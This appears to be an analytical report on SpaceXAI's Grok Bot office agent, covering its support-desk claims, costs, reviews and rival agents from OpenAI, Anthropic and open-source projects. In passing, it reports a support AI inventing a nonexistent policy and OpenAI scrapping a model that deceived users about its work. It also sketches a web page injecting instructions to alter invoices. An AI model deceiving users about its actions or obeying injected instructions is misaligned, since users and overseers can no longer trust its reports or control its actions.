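SpaceXAI's most detailed evidence concerns its own support desk. After Cursor joined the company on 14 August, the two support teams began to merge, and the company expected Grok Bot to bring in many more questions. It assigned Bots to the support queue and described the results on 22 September, in an account now under the name SpaceXSI.

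The team first connected a Bot to Plain, which holds customers' support tickets, and Linear, which tracks bugs. The Bot worked on tickets as though it were responsible for them, but it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change. This let staff check whether it understood the problem and proposed the right next step, without customers seeing its mistakes. As the results improved, the team began recording and evaluating every run. When one went wrong, they could find where and adjust the Bot. By October, a Support Bot was writing to customers.

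This is a much better way to introduce a Bot than Bennett's single demonstration, and other companies could copy it. ChatPRD's *Create the Support Bot* gives outsiders instructions for a similar method, with an hourly inbox check, a written playbook and human approval for refunds, but it adds no evidence of how well the method works.

SpaceXAI reported that support tickets rose by 175%, equivalent to going from 10,000 tickets to 27,500. It said it hired nobody to deal with them and "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". If SpaceXAI compared the merged team with Cursor's team alone, part of the rise came from tickets that SpaceXAI's own staff were already answering, and the merged team gained those staff too.

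The published account also appeared only 39 days after the merger, and few companies could recruit and train 200 people in that time. Going that long without new staff is therefore not much of an achievement unless customers got good answers without waiting longer.

### Would the company have hired 200 people?

The estimate of 200 more people has no comparison group, such as a similar support desk that faced the same rise in tickets without Grok Bot. If staffing grows in proportion to tickets, needing 200 more people for 175% more tickets implies an existing team of about 114. A merged company of this size could have a team that large, but the calculation also depends on what the team would have used instead of Grok Bot.

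Cursor already had AI support. In December 2025, its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had automated roughly 80% of its customer support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI Help Desk*). In the example above, the company might need 200 hires if people had to answer all 17,500 extra tickets. If the older system still handled 80% of them, people would answer only 3,500, and the same reasoning gives 40 hires.

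Questions about a new product may be harder to automate, so 40 could be too low. SpaceXAI may also have already accounted for the older system in its figure of 200. But a buyer can't assume from that figure that Grok Bot does 200 jobs' worth of work.

A support desk is one of the easiest places to run a proper test. For a month, the company could randomly assign incoming tickets to the old system or to Grok Bot, then compare the cost, the staff time and how many customers wrote again about the same problem.

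### The cost of 10,000 tickets

SpaceXAI says other AI support tools charge $1 to $4 for each ticket they resolve, while Grok Bot resolved some for as little as $0.20 to $0.30. Sacra's *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS* gives a narrower range for the other tools, about $0.99 to $1.50. It also describes a typical deployment that resolves 45,000 tickets a year, replacing at least $450,000 in salaries, or $10 a ticket.

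| How the company resolves tickets | Cost per ticket | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot, at the rate for its cheapest tickets | $0.20–$0.30 | $2,000–$3,000 |
| Other AI tools, according to SpaceXAI | $1–$4 | $10,000–$40,000 |
| Other AI tools, according to Sacra | $0.99–$1.50 | $9,900–$15,000 |
| Human staff, from Sacra's example | At least $10 | At least $100,000 |

At Sacra's prices, Grok Bot would save between $6,900 and $13,000 if all 10,000 tickets were the cheapest kind. Real queues also include harder tickets, and if half the tickets cost $0.25 each and the harder half cost $2 each, the bill would be $11,250 and the saving could disappear.

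A tool that charges per resolution costs nothing when it fails, whereas Grok Bot uses up allowance on every attempt. If a Bot tries all 10,000 tickets at $0.25 each and resolves 7,000, each resolution still costs only about $0.36. Staff time could cost more than the Bot, because one minute of checking per ticket, at $30 an hour, adds $5,000.

A wrong answer can cost more than any of this. In 2025, customers asked Cursor why changing devices kept logging them out. An AI support agent called "Sam" blamed a new login policy that didn't exist, and a wave of cancellations followed, Fortune reported. A system that counted only closed tickets might have recorded those replies as low-cost successes.

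*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) reports that a Bot called IncidentSweep cleared 204 related tickets in about ten minutes during an incident on 18 September, after an engineer approved the batch. That is about three seconds a ticket, so the engineer can hardly have read them all in that time. Previously, the choices were to answer each ticket individually over several hours or to send a bulk reply with less control over who received it. The Bot's advantage over a bulk reply is in choosing the right customers, and the best way to check this is to count how many of the 204 tickets received an answer to a different customer's problem.

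### What outside reviewers found

Both reviewers found Grok Bot easy to set up and liked that. The Mostly Serious reviewer, who paid $300 for a month, thought there might be no better first experience for people moving from chatbots to agents. But after a week the reviewer went back to OpenAI's Codex, because small factual errors accumulated during long jobs until the results were useless. The reviewer hadn't had this trouble with OpenAI's Sol model, though a week of ordinary work isn't a controlled comparison.

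The review in the newsletter Latent Space is more favourable, partly because the reviewer gave Grok Bot easier work. One Bot produced a daily news brief, and another checked Freshdesk, a support program, every 15 minutes for new tickets. Grok Bot had no connected app for Freshdesk, so the reviewer signed in through the Bot's browser. The reviewer estimated that connecting the two would once have taken weeks of development.

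After five days, the reviewer was using Grok Bot daily for administration, summaries and project management ("shallow work"), but kept other tools for serious programming. Bots currently seem useful mainly for shallow work, because a person can quickly judge a summary or a list of new tickets, and an occasional omission does limited harm. Watching for tickets is much easier than resolving them, so the review doesn't confirm SpaceXAI's support figures.

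eesel AI's *Grok Bot review*, from launch week, found the setup cost "close to zero" and was pleasantly surprised by "Teach a task". eesel AI sells competing support software, so its praise is worth more than that of SpaceXAI's employees. It concerns the ease of getting started, however, and a Bot that is easy to set up can still do poor work.

The reviewers at Mostly Serious and Latent Space both used the beta. SpaceXAI says version 1.0 made Bots faster and more reliable in the browser and at complex work, so some of the errors may now be rarer.

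### When the allowance shrank

The most common complaint in early November was that Bots stopped working too soon. Users said they were reaching their weekly limits much faster than before, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). One went from 56% to 100% of the allowance in an hour, and another calculated that Grok Bot had become about three times as expensive. Some were angry that nobody had warned them.

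When a user who had run out four days early asked for a reset, Musk replied on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". This helps explain the cuts and also makes the support figures less certain. The price of $0.20 to $0.30 a ticket dates from when, by Musk's account, the company was charging too little. If the cost tripled, 10,000 of the cheapest tickets would cost $6,000 to $9,000, only slightly less than Sacra's lowest price for other tools. The user's estimate was for the weekly allowance, and the cost of extra usage may not have risen as much.

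Musk told analysts in October that people were using Grok Bot more each week as it improved. That is a good sign that they find it useful. But each additional job uses SpaceXAI's computing power, often without adding subscription revenue, so heavier use could lead to further cuts.

### Why benchmarks don't settle the question

Benchmarks provide controlled measurements of models, rather than of Bots. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Grok 4.6 five points above Grok 4.5 and 23 above Grok 4.3 on its Intelligence Index. That score put SpaceXAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic in August, according to a passage quoted on Michael Tsai's blog. Cursor says it designed Grok 4.6 for long, difficult tasks with software tools, including finance and legal work.

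The index combines several tests into a single score, so a high rank doesn't show how well the model files receipts or updates a customer record. A specialised test of computer use would be closer to a Bot's work, but such tests typically use a fixed copy of a program and check the result automatically. A Bot has to work on live websites that change their layout, end its session or block its IP address.

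Even a perfect office benchmark for Grok 4.6 wouldn't establish how well Grok Bot performs, because users can't see which model Grok Bot chooses for each task. Suppose one model completes 90% of a test's tasks and another completes 70%. If Grok Bot sent half the tasks to each at random, it should complete about 80%. It could do better by sending difficult tasks to the model that handles them better, or worse by choosing badly.

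Small differences in reliability matter a lot in long jobs. If a Bot gets each step of a 20-step job right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to 36%. Bots can notice and repair some mistakes, so the real results may be better. A well-tested skill can also help a Bot do better at a familiar task than its model would on a benchmark.

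A company can learn more by testing a Bot on old invoices or call transcripts for which it already knows the right answers. It could use 50 of them, keep the Bot from changing live records, and count the errors and the minutes staff spend fixing them. The company should repeat the test from time to time, because the model may change.

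## How Grok Bot compares with agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and others

OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling office agents before Grok Bot came out in August 2026, and both have released new ones since. A company that tests a Bot on old invoices could give the same invoices to a rival's agent and compare the results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic sold in August

OpenAI had released ChatGPT Work on 9 July. Users gave it a goal, such as preparing for a sales meeting, and it gathered material from connected apps and produced a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it could work on one project for hours. On the web and on phones it ran in the cloud, while the desktop app could also use the files and programs on the user's computer. OpenAI built it on Codex, its coding agent, which already had more than 5 million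 weekly users. Over a million people used Codex for work other than software development.

In April, OpenAI also introduced workspace agents, which teams could build and share in ChatGPT or Slack. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, its own salespeople used one to research accounts, assess new leads and leave follow-up emails as drafts in their inboxes. Four months later, SpaceXAI used almost the same job as its main sales example for Grok Bot.

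Anthropic's office agent was Claude Cowork, which began in January as a preview for Mac users on the Max plan and worked on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it gained scheduled tasks in February. In March it gained the ability to operate the screen and a continuing conversation that users could reach from their phones. On 7 July it also began running in the cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* explains that it could then finish a job with the laptop closed and send any questions to the user's phone. More than 90% of its use was for work other than software development.

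Anyone choosing an office agent in August had at least two established alternatives to Grok Bot that could work while the user was away.

### What they sell now

On 29 September, OpenAI announced "dots", which are much closer to Grok Bot. A dot is a lasting agent with a name, a face and its own cloud computer. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams, or talk to it aloud, according to the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026). It can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

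OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on ChatGPT Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release was limited partly because dots need a lot of computing power (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI added them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, which it credited to improvements in efficiency. It also extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A month earlier, Grok Bot's users had complained that their allowances were shrinking.

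Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary Claude chat in September, so that users no longer had to choose between them. On 21 October it opened a preview of Claude Duet, a separate app in which Claude looks for work to do without being asked. Duet may become Anthropic's closest rival to Grok Bot, but it started with a waiting list for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, according to *Claude Duet Is Anthropic's Answer to Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI Dots* (Quintet, 2026).

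Meta's Muse is a consumer agent that is free to use, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Microsoft adapted Cowork's technology for its Copilot assistant and was testing the result in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows*.

People who would rather run an agent themselves can use OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, both open-source. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026), the Latent Space review of Grok Bot, describes OpenClaw as a platform that users own and run wherever they choose. Hermes, from Nous Research, also runs on a machine the user supplies, such as a Mac Mini at home or a rented server, according to Chawla's 19 August guide, *Grok Bot Masterclass*.

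The dates in the table are from 2026 unless marked otherwise. "Undated" refers to Nous Research's *Bot Mode*, the Hermes documentation.

| | Grok Bot | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's dots | Claude Cowork | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work runs | Cursor's cloud (12 Nov) | The cloud; also the user's computer with the desktop app (9 July) | The cloud (29 Sept) | The cloud; also the user's computer with the desktop app (7 July) | A machine the user chooses (Hermes 19 Aug, OpenClaw 5 Sept) |
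| What is separate from what | One user's computer from another's, but not one Bot from another (12 Nov) | The cloud browser from the user's own browser (Nov) | Each dot has its own computer and browser (29 Sept) | On a Mac, Cowork's virtual machine from everything except shared folders (12 Jan) | Hermes: each Bot's settings, memory and credentials (undated). OpenClaw: depends on the owner's setup (5 Sept) |
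| Do agents persist? | Yes, as named Bots (12 Nov) | It works by task, but website logins last (Nov) | Yes, and they learn from feedback (29 Sept) | One continuing thread (17 March) and a lasting memory (25 Aug) | Hermes: yes, as named Bots (undated) |
| How work starts unprompted | A schedule or event (19 Nov), or the Bot offers (2 Nov) | A schedule or event (9 July) | The dot watches ongoing work and suggests or takes the next step (29 Sept) | A schedule (Nov) | Hermes: a schedule (undated) |
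| How they sign in | Vault, 1Password, a Secure Form or takeover (12 Nov) | A secure form (Nov) | ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password (2 Dec) | Connected apps (Nov), or the user's existing logins in Chrome (Aug) | Hermes: credentials stored for each Bot (undated) |
| When they ask a person | When Auto Review or a rule calls for it (23 Nov) | Before actions that are hard to reverse and, by default, before visiting a new site (Nov) | Before sensitive actions (29 Sept) | Depends on the approval mode (Nov); before purchases in Chrome (Aug) | Hermes: before some commands (undated) |
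| Can the user pick the model? | No (12 Nov) | OpenAI launched it on GPT-5.6 (9 July) | OpenAI launched them on GPT-6 Astra (29 Sept) | Yes, for scheduled tasks (Nov) | Hermes: yes, for each Bot (undated) |
| Entry price | $30 a month for new customers (12 Oct) | Free on the desktop (9 July); the cloud browser needs Plus or above (Nov) | ChatGPT Plus (2 Dec), $20 a month in 2025 | Claude Pro (Nov), $20 a month in 2025 | No subscription, but the user supplies the machine and the model (Hermes 19 Aug, OpenClaw 5 Sept) |

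Dots look better isolated than Bots, since each dot has its own computer. This made little difference at launch, when users couldn't yet have more than one. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised only that users would "soon" control several. The isolation will matter more once someone can have a finance dot and a marketing dot, because a signed-in bank session on one computer wouldn't automatically be open on the other.

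### The same job on a laptop and in the cloud

Suppose someone needs to download receipts from a supplier's website and enter the totals in an old accounting program on their Mac. The program has no web version and no connected app. With Claude on the user's own computer, the job would go roughly like this:

1. Claude uses its Chrome extension to open the supplier's website. The user is already signed in there, so Claude can download the receipts straight away.
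2. It looks for a precise way to operate the accounting program, such as a connected tool or a typed command. If there is none, it falls back on controlling the screen.
3. It asks for permission to use the program. In Anthropic's guide from May, this permission lasts for one session, and programs with broad powers carry a warning.
4. It hides the other windows, takes screenshots and clicks through the program. No other Claude session can control the screen in the meantime, and the user can press Esc to stop.

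Anthropic wrote that guide for Claude Code, but the desktop app uses the same engine. In August, 9to5Mac described how the Chrome extension uses existing logins.

A Bot in the cloud would have to work differently:

1. The user sends the request from a phone and puts it away.
2. The Bot opens the supplier's website in the cloud computer's browser, which may not be signed in, so the Bot needs a saved login or the user's help.
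3. If the site accepts visitors from a data centre, the Bot downloads the receipts.
4. The accounting program isn't on the cloud computer, so the Bot puts the totals in a spreadsheet for the user to import.

The laptop is better for this job because the login and the program are already there. If the accounting program ran on the web, I would choose the cloud, where the job can run overnight without taking over anyone's screen. Chawla writes that people were leaving their laptops half-open so their agents could keep working. Cowork still has a version of this problem. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, a scheduled task that needs a folder on the user's computer runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open.

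An agent's mistakes on a laptop also affect the user's real files. Early users reported that Cowork had accidentally "consumed" 11 gigabytes of their files, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Announces Claude CoWork* (2026). Cowork was running in a virtual machine, but that protects only what is outside it, and the users had given Cowork permission to change the folders they shared. A cloud computer starts without any of those files, but it collects logins over time, and a Bot that deletes records in a customer database does the same damage whether it runs in the cloud or on a laptop.

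Running an agent at home doesn't keep the work private from the AI company either. Claude's screenshots of the accounting program still go to Anthropic's model. To avoid this, an OpenClaw or Hermes user would have to run the model on their own machine too.

### Bots with their own keys

Hermes also calls its agents Bots, but they don't automatically share everything. Each one is a "profile", a folder with its own settings, memory, skills, chat history and credentials.

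When a user creates a Bot, Hermes copies the main profile's API keys into it by default. For example, a finance Bot may need an API key for accounting software that a marketing Bot must not have. If that key is in the main profile, the marketing Bot gets a copy too. To prevent this, the user has to turn off copying for the marketing Bot or store the key only in the finance Bot's profile. Hermes doesn't copy single-use logins to AI providers.

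The user can then choose which skills and tools the marketing Bot has. If a malicious web page contains instructions to change an invoice, the Bot has neither the accounting tool nor the key it would need. In Grok Bot, the marketing Bot could use the accounting app as soon as the user connected it for the finance Bot.

Two Hermes Bots on one machine are less isolated than Chawla's phrase "real isolation" suggests, because their profiles are ordinary folders under the same user's account. A marketing Bot that can run commands could presumably open the finance Bot's folder and read the key, unless the owner has added another barrier. Separate profiles should prevent accidents and simple attacks, but a user who wants a stronger boundary needs to create the finance Bot on another machine, which Hermes allows.

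The separation is somewhat less convenient, because a Hermes user who wants two Bots to share an account has to set that up. Someone also has to maintain the machine. I would still prefer Hermes's approach for anything involving money, because it is easier to give a Bot access it turns out to need than to find out what it could reach all along.

Hermes also lets users inspect more, because its Bots keep their memory and skills in text files that users can open and edit. Claude offers something similar without self-hosting. Since 25 August, it has listed by topic what it remembers from chat and Cowork, and users can edit or delete each item. Grok Bot's users still have to ask a Bot what it remembers.

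### An easier OpenClaw, or a late ChatGPT Work?

SpaceXAI's main selling point was that Grok Bot needed little setup. Constellation Research thought the company was betting on a low learning curve, an easy interface and the ability to run several specialist Bots under a manager. McAteer compared using Grok Bot to unboxing a MacBook, and compared OpenClaw to Linux, which gives users more freedom but also more to configure. McAteer connected X by finding it in a catalogue, clicking and signing in, without editing a configuration file or pasting an API key.

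Grok Bot's advantage in ease of setup has narrowed. OpenClaw 2.0 came out the same week as McAteer's review, with a quick start that could reuse a Claude Code or Codex login. It also had a browser app for much of the remaining setup. Easy setup does little to distinguish Grok Bot from ChatGPT Work or Cowork, whose makers also supply the cloud computers and connect apps for the user.

SpaceXAI also wanted people to message a Bot as they would a colleague. McAteer found the names and roles useful as well as charming, because they let people think about who should do a job instead of which tool to open. Anthropic had offered a similar feature since June with Claude Tag, which lets a team assign Claude work by mentioning it in Slack. Cat Wu, who leads product for Cowork, told Reuters that many of the capabilities already existed but that tagging Claude like a coworker was "really powerful", according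 to Quartz (2026).

The third part of the pitch was the bundle with Cursor, which offered Bots to programmers who already paid for a coding agent. OpenAI had done much the same in July, when it combined chat, Work and Codex in one desktop app and gave free users access to all three.

The press had good reason to describe SpaceXAI as catching up. 龙, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, called Grok Bot the company's latest attempt to close the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI and noted Anthropic's early lead in agents for business. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) described a crowded market a month before Grok Bot became public.

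By October, Grok Bot was at least being compared with its rivals. Quintet presented Duet as Anthropic's answer to Grok Bot, Muse and dots. A headline from the same day, however, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (Bonifacic, 2026), left Grok Bot out. Headlines are weak evidence of what Anthropic was responding to, but they suggest that Grok Bot hadn't become the standard point of comparison.

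Some people also avoided the product because of its maker, even though they thought well of it. Michael Tsai's blog quotes Dare Obasanjo, who had heard from people he trusted that Grok Bot had "nailed OpenClaw/Hermes for the masses" but refused on principle to use it. Tsai didn't trust xAI or Meta with his data, but guessed that most people would eventually set such worries aside to get results.

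### What was new in August

Most of Grok Bot's individual features already existed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent with "its own computer" 13 months before Grok Bot. In December 2025, eight months before Grok Bot's "Teach a task", Claude's Chrome extension could already learn a task from a recording. Cowork had run jobs on a schedule since February, and ChatGPT Work could also start jobs after an event. Teams could share an OpenAI agent in April, while SpaceXAI released Team Bots at the end of September.

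Chawla finds it more original that Grok Bot gives each person one computer instead of giving each task its own. Devin, a coding agent, started every session from a saved copy of its machine and lost anything the user hadn't saved. Manus, a general agent, put its machine to sleep between tasks and eventually recycled it. But Manus also sold an always-on computer, so a lasting machine wasn't new. Grok Bot added a group of named agents that share one computer, including its logins and files, and pass work to each other in group chats.

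Grok Bot may also have been briefly ahead in its ability to sign in to websites. OpenAI said in a 22 July version of its browser guide that ChatGPT Work's cloud browser did not accept passwords and stopped at login pages. Chawla wrote on 19 August that users could sign in by taking over the browser, and that they would stay signed in. OpenAI may have added this in the four weeks between, or Chawla may have been thinking of the older ChatGPT agent, which did let users log in.

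By November, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a secure form, much like Grok Bot's, that hides the password from the model. A second model checks the request and the website for signs of phishing before the form appears, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also notes. This check is a useful addition because hiding a password from the model doesn't help if the user types it into a fake website.

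Rivals have also caught up on teams of agents. In August, Chawla saw group chats and handoffs as an advantage of Grok Bot over Hermes. Hermes now has named Bots, routines and group chats of two to six Bots, the same size as Grok Bot's. The two products share so many terms and limits that Nous Research probably used Grok Bot as a model.

Grok Bot was behind dots in other areas. Its 1.0 release on 2 November was promoted for offering help unprompted and working in Microsoft Teams, but dots already had both features five weeks earlier. Anthropic added some features after Grok Bot did. Grok Bot could connect to bank accounts in September and join video calls by 2 November, while Claude gained bank connections on 5 November and a meeting assistant a week later. However, Anthropic was more cautious with bank data. Cowork's scheduled tasks can't use linked accounts, whereas any Bot can use Grok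 Bot's Finance app.

Features move between these products so quickly that a feature a rival lacks this month is a weak reason to choose an agent. How well each agent does the work matters more, but there is little evidence about that for any of them. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried several agents and was most impressed by dots. Newton's dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. These are realistic office tasks, but Newton's testing was limited, and he didn't run a controlled comparison with Grok Bot.

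OpenAI's agents aren't free of the problems that worry Grok Bot's users either. The day before it announced dots, OpenAI said it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Such deception is especially harmful from an agent that works unsupervised. OpenAI launched dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned.

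### Running on a competitor's model

Grok Bot competes with Anthropic's agents, but it may send tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as SpaceXAI confirmed in November. Anthropic released that model on 22 September and says it does most jobs about as well as Fable 5.1, a more powerful model, and costs 60% as much to run as Opus 5. That makes it an obvious choice for a service that has to pay for long office jobs.

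If a Grok model does the work, SpaceXAI pays to run its own chips. If Opus does it, SpaceXAI presumably pays Anthropic for the tokens, so some of its customers' money goes to a company that sells Cowork and Duet. SpaceXAI can keep more of the money by using its own models, but if they do the job less well, customers have a reason to switch to Anthropic.

Anthropic can offer the same model in its own products, so Grok Bot can't win those customers with a better model. It has to win them with its shared computer, teams of Bots, ease of use or price.

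Supply is also a risk. Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June and began restoring it almost three weeks later, on 1 July. The suspension came before Grok Bot launched, and there is no sign that it was aimed at competitors. If a model became unavailable in this way, Grok Bot could send the work to another one.

The best argument for SpaceXAI's approach is also the ability to switch models, which lets Grok Bot use a better model when Grok is behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have more reason to keep their agents on their own models. Microsoft also relies on a competitor, having used Cowork's technology in its own assistant.

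McAteer found a way around Grok Bot's hidden choice of model, at least for programming. One of McAteer's Bots sends visual design to Claude Code, debugging to Codex and simpler jobs to Grok Build, all of which are available on its cloud computer. This restores some control, but the user needs access to all three tools, and the Bot that assigns the work still runs on whatever model Grok Bot picks. Someone who mainly wants Opus 5.5 is better off buying it from Anthropic, because a Grok Bot subscription doesn't guarantee that any particular task will use it.
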